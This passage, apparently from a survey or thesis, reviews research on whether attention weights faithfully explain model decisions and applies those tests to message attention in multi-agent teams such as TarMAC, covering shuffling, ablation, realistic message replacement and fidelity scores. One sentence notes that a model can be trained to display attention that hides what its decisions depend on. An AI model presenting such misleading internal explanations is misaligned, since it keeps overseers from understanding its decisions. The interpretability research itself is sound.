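| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately, and its attention weights agree with the gradients much better than the recurrent encoder's do. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder itself weakens the agreement. It can carry information about any word to any position, so a high weight at the position of "waste" is not necessarily a high weight on the word "waste".

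Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is essentially random, and this lowers τ, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Noise alone would have lowered τ in all three pairwise comparisons, but gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on almost every task.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different weights change the prediction by keeping the word vectors and randomly reassigning the weights, 100 times for each text. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but shuffling the weights changed its output by a median of only 0.006. The paper also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, adversarial weights that emphasized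 "was" gave the same prediction. On many texts, the adversarial weights came close to the maximum possible difference from the originals.

Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these summaries are practically enough to establish the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the classifier's output.

### Removing items until the decision changes

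Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors reflect. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1.

Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in a model that attends to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents, even though most had only a few sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant. For example, if several sentences mention sports, the model can lose one and still choose the right topic.

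Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. If four items have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the decision depends only on the third, this order takes three removals. A ranking that put the third item first would take one. They compared the attention order with a random order and with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each weight.

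The attention order usually changed the model's decision in fewer removals than the random order, but in more than the gradient order. In every model whose encoder mixed context into the word vectors, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order. In models without such an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which fits the evidence better than saying that attention is or isn't an explanation.

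### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as independent of the model. The parts of a model that compute its weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it unsurprising that such weights exist. A yes-or-no classifier reduces a text to one number, and an average movie review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights lead to the same number, as follows from the algebra of attention.

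The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. They agree that finding very different weights for the same prediction is a concern if the explanation has to be faithful. If it only has to be plausible, those alternative weights are not a problem, but researchers then have to ask people what they find convincing, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

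Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- Train the model with equal weights. If it does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention and can't settle the dispute. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one of the news tasks.
- Train the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights for patients without diabetes varied a lot between runs, so adversarial weights that differ from the originals are less impressive there.
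- Give the trained weights to a simpler model that reads each word without context, and see whether they help it.
- Train a complete second model to give the same predictions with different weights.

For the last test, the second model $a$ learns to minimize

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model, TVD is the difference between their predictions and KL is the difference between their weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ.

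Such models exist. On movie reviews, one reached an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with weights almost as different from the original's as possible (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69). But the simpler model scored lower with this model's weights (0.700) than with equal weights (0.863) or the original's weights (0.905). On most datasets, forcing the weights to differ also changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

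Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. The simpler model shows that the original weights tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves, but not that the original model relied on those words. The adversarial model is a different model from the original, and its encoder may have moved information to other positions, so each set of weights could be a faithful account of how its own model works. A trained adversary therefore shows that the task doesn't determine the weights, but it leaves open whether a given model's weights are faithful.

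### When a second text sets the weights

Much of the evidence against attention as an explanation came from models that classify a single text, which use the same query vector for every document. When a model answers a question about a text, the query depends on the question, so the same text can get different weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the weights in both kinds of model in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. The table gives accuracy in percent.

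| Task | Source of the query | Original weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Fixed | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| News topics | Fixed | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Second sentence | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| Questions about CNN articles | Question | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| Questions that need one fact from a story | Question | 96.1 | 28.3 |

On the sentence task, a model with shuffled weights does about as well as guessing among the three possible answers. Across all the experiments, shuffling lowered scores by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the query was fixed and by between 28 and 69 points when it came from a second text.

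*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) similarly reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training an adversary, which works for text classification, failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference.

These results are relevant to teams of agents because a TarMAC receiver computes its query from its own state. The receiver is more like a model that answers questions than one that classifies reviews, so its attention weights probably matter more than the early experiments suggest.

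A large drop in performance doesn't mean that the weights rank the inputs correctly, because a model can depend heavily on getting its attention roughly right while most of the ranking means little. Equal weights were about as harmful as shuffled ones, so the experiment mainly shows that the model needs some selection among the inputs. On the CNN questions, where shuffling ruins performance, Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients.

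### Attempts to make attention more faithful

Recurrent encoders may weaken attention as an explanation by mixing words together. To reduce this mixing, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, penalized the distance between each word's original vector and the vector the encoder produced for it. In another version, they also trained the model to predict missing words so that it would retain information about each one. They consider it a good sign when shuffling the attention weights changes a model's predictions, because fewer alternative explanations then fit the same output.

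In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that ignores context, and multiplied it into the word's contribution. They tested five encoders, including BERT. Without the extra score, deleting the most-attended word changed the model's decision only 8.4% of the time with one form of attention and 5.4% with dot-product attention. When they ranked words by weight multiplied by gradient, adding the score raised the rate for dot-product attention from 8.2% to as much as 12.6%. When they ranked words by raw weight, the rate fell slightly, so an attention map taken directly from the modified model would have been no better at picking out the decisive word.

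Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model to determine how one person or thing in a sentence feels about another. Ordinary attention often missed the words the model relied on, so they trained the attention to match words that human annotators had marked. Performance rose by 4 to 8 points, and the attention then pointed to words that affected the prediction, which they checked by masking each word and measuring the model's confidence. The check was necessary because a model can learn to attend to the words people chose while basing its answer on others. Researchers can also train a model to display attention that hides what its decisions depend on.

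### High weights on evidence against the answer

Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input supports an answer or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this causes a misreading. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the input supported that answer, confidence should fall.

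Removing the most-attended input raised the model's confidence in its answer for 28% of news articles, 31% of Yelp reviews and 40% of questions about images, which means that input had worked against the answer. Ranking inputs by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, and removing the top one reduced these rates to 3%, 2% and 6%. The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, so some of raw attention's failures may involve inputs that had little effect.

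*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) found the same limitation in a model for tables of data, where causes that raised a variable got as much attention as causes that lowered it. But attention in late layers did separate a variable's direct causes from other variables almost perfectly (a score of up to 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5). Stronger causes also got more attention.

### Do heat maps help people?

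*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) reports an experiment with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. Each saw images of birds and the species that a neural network predicted, then judged which images the network would get right or wrong. Some saw no explanations, some saw one of five kinds of heat map, and the rest saw other kinds of explanation, such as the concepts behind a prediction or the change to an image that would have altered the prediction.

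People who saw heat maps did not predict the network's successes and failures significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Explanations based on concepts or altered images did improve predictions. Participants rated the usefulness of heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the usefulness of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Heat maps also did not help people tell more reliable networks from less reliable ones.

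The study's title claims too much, because the network had no attention mechanism. The heat maps came from gradients and similar methods, which estimate after the fact how important each part of an image was. The result is still a warning for anyone who shows operators an attention map of a team. Even a map that correctly highlights important areas may not help people predict when the system will fail.

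### Newer models

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work, and research methods have changed too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the dispute led researchers to move from looking at attention patterns to changing attention heads and measuring the effect. In a typical example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, and then by the measured effect of replacing the head's output.

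Raw weights are still misleading in some newer models. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a problem in number theory, where each input belongs to a number. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime numbers matter, but not which ones. The inputs for 11 and 13 got the most attention, but replacing inputs showed that the one for 31 had the largest effect, although its weight was below 0.01 in the attention head that the paper compares. The input for 11 was not among the ten with the largest effects.

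In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), a transformer combines the outputs of its earlier layers using weights similar to attention weights. One of these outputs had less than half the weight of another but five times its effect on the model's answer. A third had a weight of about 0.09 and no detectable effect.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its method learns how much each attention head in a language model should count by comparing the heads' weights with the effects of removing parts of the source text. The resulting combination predicts these effects about as well as methods that need far more computation. Attention therefore contains usable information about what a model relies on, but researchers have to calibrate it against experiments first.

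### Running the same tests on a team

To shuffle a receiver's weights, a researcher would keep all the values, reassign the weights among the senders and compare the receiver's action probabilities before and after. A four-agent TarMAC team has only 24 possible orders, counting the receiver's own message, so a researcher could easily try them all. Comparing rankings is harder in a small team because three senders have only six possible rankings. The weights would match the true order of importance by luck one time in six, so researchers would need to pool many timesteps.

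Removing a sender and rescaling the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did with sentences, has an effect that we can calculate exactly. If $c_j^{(-i)}$ is the aggregated message without sender $i$, then

$$c_j - c_j^{(-i)} = \frac{\alpha_{ji}}{1-\alpha_{ji}}\,(v_i - c_j).$$

In the running example, removing sender 1 raises the message from 0.76 to about 2.08. Most of the increase comes from sender 3, whose large value now has three times as much weight. The test therefore measures the combined effect of removing sender 1 and giving the other senders more weight.

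Polarity is also a concern for teams, because the sign of a message's effect depends on its value. Suppose a car has a 0.7 probability of braking while attending mostly to another car's report of a clear road. If ignoring that report raises the probability to 0.9, the attention map has highlighted the main evidence against braking.

Serrano and Smith could not search every group of words for the smallest one whose removal changes a decision, because there were too many. In a team of five, a researcher could try every group of senders and check whether the most-attended senders are the smallest group whose removal changes the action. If the action stays the same even without any messages, no attention map can explain it as a response to a message.

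Adversarial weights are easier to find than weights that give exactly the same aggregated message. If a car chooses between gas and brake, only its probability of braking has to stay the same, so in a large team many sets of weights can qualify even when the value vectors are long. Adversarial weights are harder to find for an agent with memory, because the message also enters its recurrent state, and weights that leave the present action unchanged may alter a later one.

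Small changes also add up over an episode. Jain and Wallace allowed their adversarial weights to change a classifier's output by 0.01. If a car's action probabilities shift by that much at each of 50 steps, there is about a 39% chance that at least one action will differ. After that, the car's teammates see and react to something different. To find out whom one receiver relies on at one moment, a researcher should replay the recorded situation, change only that receiver's weights, and look at its next action. Letting the episode continue instead measures how much the weights matter to the whole team's reward.

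The text results suggest mixed expectations for such experiments. TarMAC agents set their own queries, as in the tasks where shuffling did the most damage. They also compute their messages from a recurrent state that contains earlier observations and messages, much like the states of the encoders whose attention weights were hardest to interpret. Changing a receiver's weights could therefore have a large effect even when the most-attended teammate isn't the one that first saw the relevant fact.

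Published studies of agent teams have run only the simplest versions of these tests. Li and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights in their predator-prey team with equal ones. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), a mask makes each agent attend only to itself when it acts. Masking tests whether a policy can work without communication, but not which teammate it relied on.

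The equal-weights test has two versions, and their results can differ widely. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points when Vashishth and colleagues trained a movie-review model with equal weights from the start, and by 6.3 points when they imposed equal weights on a model already trained with attention. The comparisons between TarMAC and teams that average their messages use the first version. No published study appears to have shuffled a trained team's attention weights, trained a second team to take the same actions with different attention weights, or checked how often the most-attended message opposes the action taken.

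## What happens when a message is changed or removed

Shuffling a receiver's attention weights tests whether it matters how the receiver combines its messages. A more basic test is to change one message and check whether the receiver acts differently. Lowe and colleagues ran this test on agents much simpler than TarMAC's and found that the messages were informative, but the receivers almost always ignored them.

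### Two agents and a table of payoffs

The two agents play matrix games, in which both choose an action at the same time and a table lists each agent's reward for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, but if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Before acting, each agent sends one symbol to the other. A randomly chosen agent goes first, and the other sees that symbol before replying. The symbols have no preset meaning, and sending one doesn't reduce an agent's reward. Lowe and colleagues used games with 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and gave the agents 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

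When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate, and each usually settled on one action. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new random payoffs for every round. Both agents saw both sets of payoffs, but neither knew what the other would do, so an announcement could be useful.

The messages did come to predict the sender's next action. The measure for this is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

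$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},$$

where $p(a,m)$ is the share of games in which the agent sends $m$ and then does $a$. The score is zero if the two are unrelated. With two equally likely actions, a perfect announcement scores about 0.69, and a symbol that matches the action 80% of the time scores about 0.19. The measure comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses a version scaled by the maximum possible entropy.

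In the smallest games, the trained agents scored about 0.2, while agents that sent random symbols scored 0.001. A plot of the learned policies also showed one agent clearly signaling its next move. Both results seemed to show that the agents had learned to communicate.

### From the sender's action to the receiver's

Speaker consistency leaves out the receiver. Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with the receiver's action, but it can miss real listening. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. If payoffs are random, the best reply to "action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the rest. Averaged over games, the message and the reply look unrelated, although the receiver uses the message every time. A correlation between attention and action, averaged over many episodes, could miss listening in the same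 way.

Lowe and colleagues' own measure, the *causal influence of communication*, avoids this by changing the message within a single game:

1. Set up a new game and record what each agent sees.
2. For each symbol, record how likely the sender is to send it in this game.
3. Give the receiver each symbol in turn, keep everything else the same, and record its action probabilities.
4. From these probabilities, compute the mutual information between symbol and action for this game alone.
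5. Repeat for many games and average the results.

Suppose the sender is equally likely to send either of two symbols, and a car brakes with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The influence is then about 0.37. If the car brakes with probability 0.5 after either symbol, the influence is zero.

Because of step 2, the procedure would always give zero for TarMAC, where an agent's hidden state completely determines its message. The mutual information is zero whenever the sender is certain to send one particular symbol, even if the receiver would react strongly to a different one. Researchers would instead have to substitute messages that the agent sends in other situations.

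### Receivers that saw only noise

As a control, Lowe and colleagues trained agents that always saw a random symbol instead of the one their partner had sent, so no sender's message could affect anyone. The table compares these agents with the normal ones and two other variants.

| | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
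| Speaker consistency, receivers see random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Speaker consistency, message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for message and action | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Causal influence, average | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Causal influence, floor | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Games within 2% of the floor | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

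Replacing the messages with noise made no detectable difference to speaker consistency or to the rewards (1.42 against 1.43 in the smallest games).

When changing the message has no effect, the reported causal influence is at its floor, the natural logarithm of the number of symbols (about 1.386 for four symbols), although the published formula gives zero. The reported values seem to include a constant, so that only the excess over the floor is meaningful. On that reading, influence in the smallest games averages 0.022 out of a possible 0.69. Messages may still have mattered in a minority of those games. If influence was zero in the 89.3% near the floor, it averaged about 0.2 in the others.

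### Why ignored messages predicted actions

Each agent had one network with two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. The network can choose actions well only if its last shared layer separates situations that call for different actions. The message output reads from the same layer, so its symbols tend to differ between those situations too, even if its own weights are random. This explains why an untrained message output scored almost as high as a trained one, and why the effect nearly vanished when Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks. The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds.

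Lowe and colleagues suspect that this could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, though they don't claim it is common. TarMAC computes both from the same hidden state, so a probe might predict a TarMAC agent's next move from its message even if training had never shaped the messages. The probe's success would therefore be weak evidence of communication.

The receivers may not have used the available information because they didn't need it. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's action, with and without its message. The message did not noticeably improve the predictions, because the payoffs already showed what the agent was likely to do. Cars that can see each other may also have little need for messages.

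Receivers use messages when they have no other source of information. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a receiver in a game with a private target chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Swapping only the message changed the receiver's action probability by 0.998 on average. The paper limits the claim to this task, which the researchers redesigned after an earlier game gave a negative result.

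### The nearest thing to an attention weight

The agents in the matrix games had no attention mechanism. The closest equivalent is the receiver's first layer's weights on the incoming message. If these are all zero, the message cannot affect the receiver. But Lowe and colleagues found that they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, even though the receivers relied on the payoffs and hardly used the messages. Later layers can cancel or discard what the first layer passes on.

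The same can happen in TarMAC, whose recurrent network may ignore the aggregated message whatever the attention weights are.

Unlike the first-layer numbers, which stay the same in every round, attention weights change from moment to moment, so they could in principle track when a message is useful. An attention weight close to zero is also less conclusive than a zero in the first layer, because a different signature from the same sender could raise it. The matrix games therefore show that a message can be ignored despite a large weight, but not how often this happens in teams that use attention.

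### When deletion breaks the receiver

The simplest intervention is to delete a message, but this can make a message look essential even when it contains no information. Suppose a sender always sends the value 5, whatever it sees. The receiving car adds this to its own reading of danger, which runs from 0 to 4, and brakes when the total is above 7. If a researcher sets the message to zero, the car never brakes again and soon crashes.

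Lowe and colleagues advise against judging communication by switching off a trained team's channel. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they were trained on, and a message of zeros may be such an input. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* adds that the channel's extra capacity may have helped the agents learn, even if they never used the channel to communicate.

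With attention, it isn't even obvious what deletion means. The table applies three versions to sender 1 in the three-sender example.

| Change to sender 1 | Aggregated message |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Value set to zero | 0.69 |
| Value and signature set to zero | 1.64 |
| Sender removed, other weights rescaled | 2.08 |

The first version lowers the aggregated message and the other two raise it. A signature of zeros gets a score of 0 but in this case still receives 21% of the attention. A paper that reports the effect of "removing" a message needs to specify which version it used.

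Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. If a text model's confidence drops when researchers replace a word with a blank, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop. But the model never saw such blanks in training, so its reaction may depend on its random initial weights rather than on anything it learned. People who read an importance score don't expect it to reflect those initial weights.

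To remedy this, they added a copy of each text with most of the words removed to the training data, so the model saw blanks during training. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Researchers could similarly train a team with randomly dropped messages, but that would produce a different team, and tests on it would not explain one already in use.

### Replacing a message with a realistic one

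To test an existing team, a researcher can replace a message with one that the same agent sent at a different time. In the car example, the replacement would also be 5, so nothing would change, which is the right result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this kind of replacement removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps whatever is constant.

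Many papers could run this test with data they already have. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a predator-prey episode in which one agent finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts. A second agent, blind by design, reverses direction at step 10 and heads for the prey. The second agent's blindness makes this episode more convincing than most, but it is only one episode, and the agent might have turned anyway. The paper also samples ten messages from moments when an agent first sees the prey and ten from episodes where no agent sees it, to check that messages about the same event resemble each other. Giving the blind agent one of the no-prey messages at step 9 instead would show whether the broadcast made it turn.

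In TarMAC, a researcher can also replace the value and the signature separately. If only the signature carries information, replacing the whole message will have an effect, but replacing the value alone will not. For example, a sender may always send the same value but use a signature that draws more attention after it sees the prey. However, combining a value from one moment with a signature from another may create a pair that the receiver has never encountered.

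Even a realistic replacement can exaggerate how useful a message is. A predator that receives "south" instead of "north" walks the wrong way and does worse than if it had explored without a message. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. They suggest using the constant replacement that does the least damage. A random replacement unrelated to the current situation amounts to picking a constant at random, so on average it does at least as much damage as the best constant. Any extra damage must come from spoofing.

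The choice of replacement can greatly change how much damage a test measures. Li and Janson replaced the outputs of parts of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the right name. For the median part, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 17.7% as much as values borrowed from other sentences. These figures come from parts inside one model and may not carry over to messages between agents. Still, they suggest that the replacement should depend on the question. A borrowed message is a good test of whether the receiver uses the message, while the best constant gives a better estimate of how much the information helps.

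Zhang and Emu show how much the choice of comparison can matter, using language models that pass each other internal vectors. On school-level math problems, the sender's message lowered the smaller receiver's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. A message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, 5.17 more than the correct message did. A researcher who tested only with and without a message would have concluded that the channel had almost no effect.

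On competition problems, the same model gained 15.00 points from the right message and 8.33 points from a message about another problem. Having any message therefore helped, perhaps because it involves extra computation. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write the message to itself. On the school-level problems, the receiver scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the difference could be due to chance. The message's content was useful on those problems, but it may not have required a second agent.

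Replacing the symbols in a message can miss information that agents convey in other ways. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports that some agents learned to communicate through the number of turns they took before ending a game, whatever symbols they sent.

### Effects that appear later

A message can also change an action several steps after it arrives. A car that receives a warning about a blocked junction may store the warning in its recurrent state and brake only when it reaches the junction. The message's causal influence on the car's next action would then be close to zero.

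Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages the sender might plausibly send, delivering each in the same situation, and comparing how the nearby agents behave over a limited number of steps. This takes more computation, and the result is harder to attribute to one receiver because a third agent may respond to the first receiver's movements, which can also convey information. In one game in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that turned away from an apple patch showed another agent, which couldn't see the patch, that no apples had grown.

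Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, account for delayed effects by randomizing an agent's actions and measuring the reward for the whole episode. They score agents rather than messages, so a scout that sends vital reports from a spot where its movements don't matter could score low if it kept sending them while its actions were randomized.

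### What a piece of information is worth to one receiver

In *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication*, Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues (2026) estimate what each piece of a message is worth to each receiver. In their simulated junction, a roadside unit observes three hazards and can send any of 8 to 10 pieces of information to each of four receivers. Some pieces describe a hazard's type or movement, and others are duplicates, out of date or contradictory. Each receiver then chooses to go, slow down, brake or swerve.

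The method has three stages:

1. Before a receiver acts, the researchers randomly decide which pieces it gets, and they record how well it does.
2. They train a model to predict the outcome from the delivered pieces and from what the sender knows about the receiver.
3. A piece's leave-one-out value is the predicted outcome with everything delivered, minus the prediction with that piece withheld. They also compute Shapley values.

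The receivers had trained on random subsets of the pieces, so removing a piece largely avoids the problem of giving them unfamiliar input.

The accuracy of the estimates depended on when the randomization took place. When it happened before the receiver acted, the estimates had the right sign for 68.4% of the pieces whose effect wasn't negligible, as judged by extensive simulation, and the rank correlation between estimated and simulated values was 0.302. When the researchers assigned the missing pieces only after the receiver had acted on the full message, the figures were 50.3% and 0.008. In a third version, the receivers also acted on the full message, but the researchers hid pieces from the prediction model alone. This gave 63.8% of signs right and a correlation of 0.256. A log of ordinary operation, where every message arrives, can therefore still be informative, though less so than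 randomized delivery.

A correlation of 0.302 is modest, but the estimates were still useful. When the sender could send only some of the pieces, choosing them by each receiver's own leave-one-out values worked better than choosing at random or using one ranking for all four receivers. Even when the sender could send everything, sending a subset worked better. The best subset, found by trying them all, scored 0.4653, compared with 0.3739 for the full message. Some pieces made the receivers' decisions worse, which an attention weight cannot show.

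Dehghani and colleagues mention TarMAC as related work but do not compare their values with attention weights. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues propose using Shapley values to choose among whole messages from teammates. They also warn that taking messages from everyone can confuse an agent.

All such values depend on the intervention. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, scored the importance of each member of language-model teams on a planning task. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents concentrated the importance on a few members, while replacing each agent's underlying model with another spread it much more evenly. Asking a language model to imagine the removal was cheaper, but it gave the wrong outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the real team failed.

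### How much of TarMAC's traffic a team can do without

If many messages have no effect, a team should be able to manage with fewer. In *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a gate for sending, like IC3Net's, and subtracted a penalty for every message from the training objective. Half the training episodes had no penalty, which kept the agents from ending communication before they had learned to send anything useful. A receiver that got no new message reused the last one to help it retain information.

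In the predator-prey task, ten agents have 80 steps to gather on one square of a 20-by-20 grid, and each sees only the four neighboring squares. The table shows TarMAC's results with two ways of training the gates. The message counts appear to be per agent, since 711 is nine teammates times 79 steps.

| Setting | Messages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 14% |
| Every message sent | 711 | 81% |
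| Low penalty, gates trained by gradient | 182 | 83% |
| Low penalty, gates trained by trial and error | 72 | 66% |
| High penalty, gates trained by gradient | 7 | 21% |
| High penalty, gates trained by trial and error | 4 | 31% |

The team could do without about three quarters of its traffic at no cost, but success fell steeply when it cut much more.

The gated team learned to work with fewer messages, and its receivers kept attending to old messages when no new ones came. Without that reuse, TarMAC did not learn the task at all under the low penalty. The reduction in messages therefore doesn't mean that receivers in the original team ignored three quarters of theirs.

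The reduction in messages also depends on the task. In a simpler game, one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward and has to tell the others, so a single broadcast is enough. With all messages sent, the other agents earned 18.35 out of 20. Under the penalty, this fell to 12.62 or 4.58, depending on how Vijay and colleagues trained the gates. With a variant that gives each message its own weight between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to add up to 1, the agents still earned 17.12 while the sender used fewer than seven messages.

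Vijay and colleagues suspect that softmax interferes with the gates, and their formula suggests how. A silent agent gets a score of zero, but softmax still gives it a share of the attention. If one agent speaks with a score of 2 and four others are silent, the speaker gets only 65% of the weight, and the remaining 35% goes to empty messages. The speaker's message therefore arrives weaker whenever the other agents are silent. This can't be the full explanation, because on predator-prey under the low penalty, ordinary TarMAC did better than the variant with both ways of training the gates.

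When agents send messages matters as well as how many they send. In a navigation task where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, a team with learned gates finished in 16.35 steps on average while sending 29% of its messages. A team trained with random gates that let through 30% took 22.17 steps. The learned gates evidently let messages through when they were more useful, which neither a message count nor the size of an attention weight would show.

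## How well attention identifies the links that matter in a team

Kailas and colleagues weakened links in trained teams to test whether attention identifies the links that affect the agents' actions. They ran the same test on two methods designed to find such links. Lowe and colleagues changed messages but had no attention weights to check, and most researchers who publish attention maps do so without changing messages or links.

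### Agents that cannot see each other

The agents in all three tasks observe their own position and velocity but can't sense their teammates, so they learn about each other only from messages. In *blind navigation*, each agent also knows its own goal and has to reach it without collisions. In *passage*, the team starts in formation on one side of a wall, goes through a narrow gap and gets back into formation on the other side. In *discovery*, the team searches for a landmark that an agent can detect only from nearby, and at least two agents have to reach it at the same time.

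Kailas and colleagues trained teams of three, four and five agents on each of three tasks, giving nine settings, and evaluated each condition over 50 episodes. Every agent receives messages from all the others and from itself. The policies have a single layer of GATv2, a revised graph attention network that lets each receiver rank the senders differently. They have no recurrent memory, so an agent's message depends only on its current observation. This setup should make it easier for attention to identify the links that matter, because there is one attention map per timestep and no message passes on information from another.

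### Attention and its competitors

The simplest explanation treats each attention weight as the importance of a link.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that assigns each link a strength between 0 and 1. For each case separately, it searches for a small set of strong links that are enough for the network to make its original prediction.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which trains a small second network on many cases to decide which messages to keep. GraphMask drops as many messages as it can without changing the output much, and replaces each one with a learned constant.

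### Scoring an explanation

Let $G$ be the team's full set of links, $G_S$ the explanation, and $F$ the policy's output. The complement, $G \setminus G_S$, reverses the strengths, so a link with strength 0.7 in the explanation has 0.3 in the complement. Two scores compare the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|.$$

*Positive fidelity*, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, measures whether the explanation is necessary. It is high if the output changes a lot without the highlighted links. *Negative fidelity*, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, measures whether the explanation is sufficient, and it is low if the highlighted links alone reproduce the output. Kailas and colleagues subtract the negative score from the positive one to get a single number, where higher is better. They also report *unfaithfulness*,

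$$1 - \exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big),$$

which is 0 if the explanation reproduces the original action probabilities exactly and approaches 1 as the two diverge.

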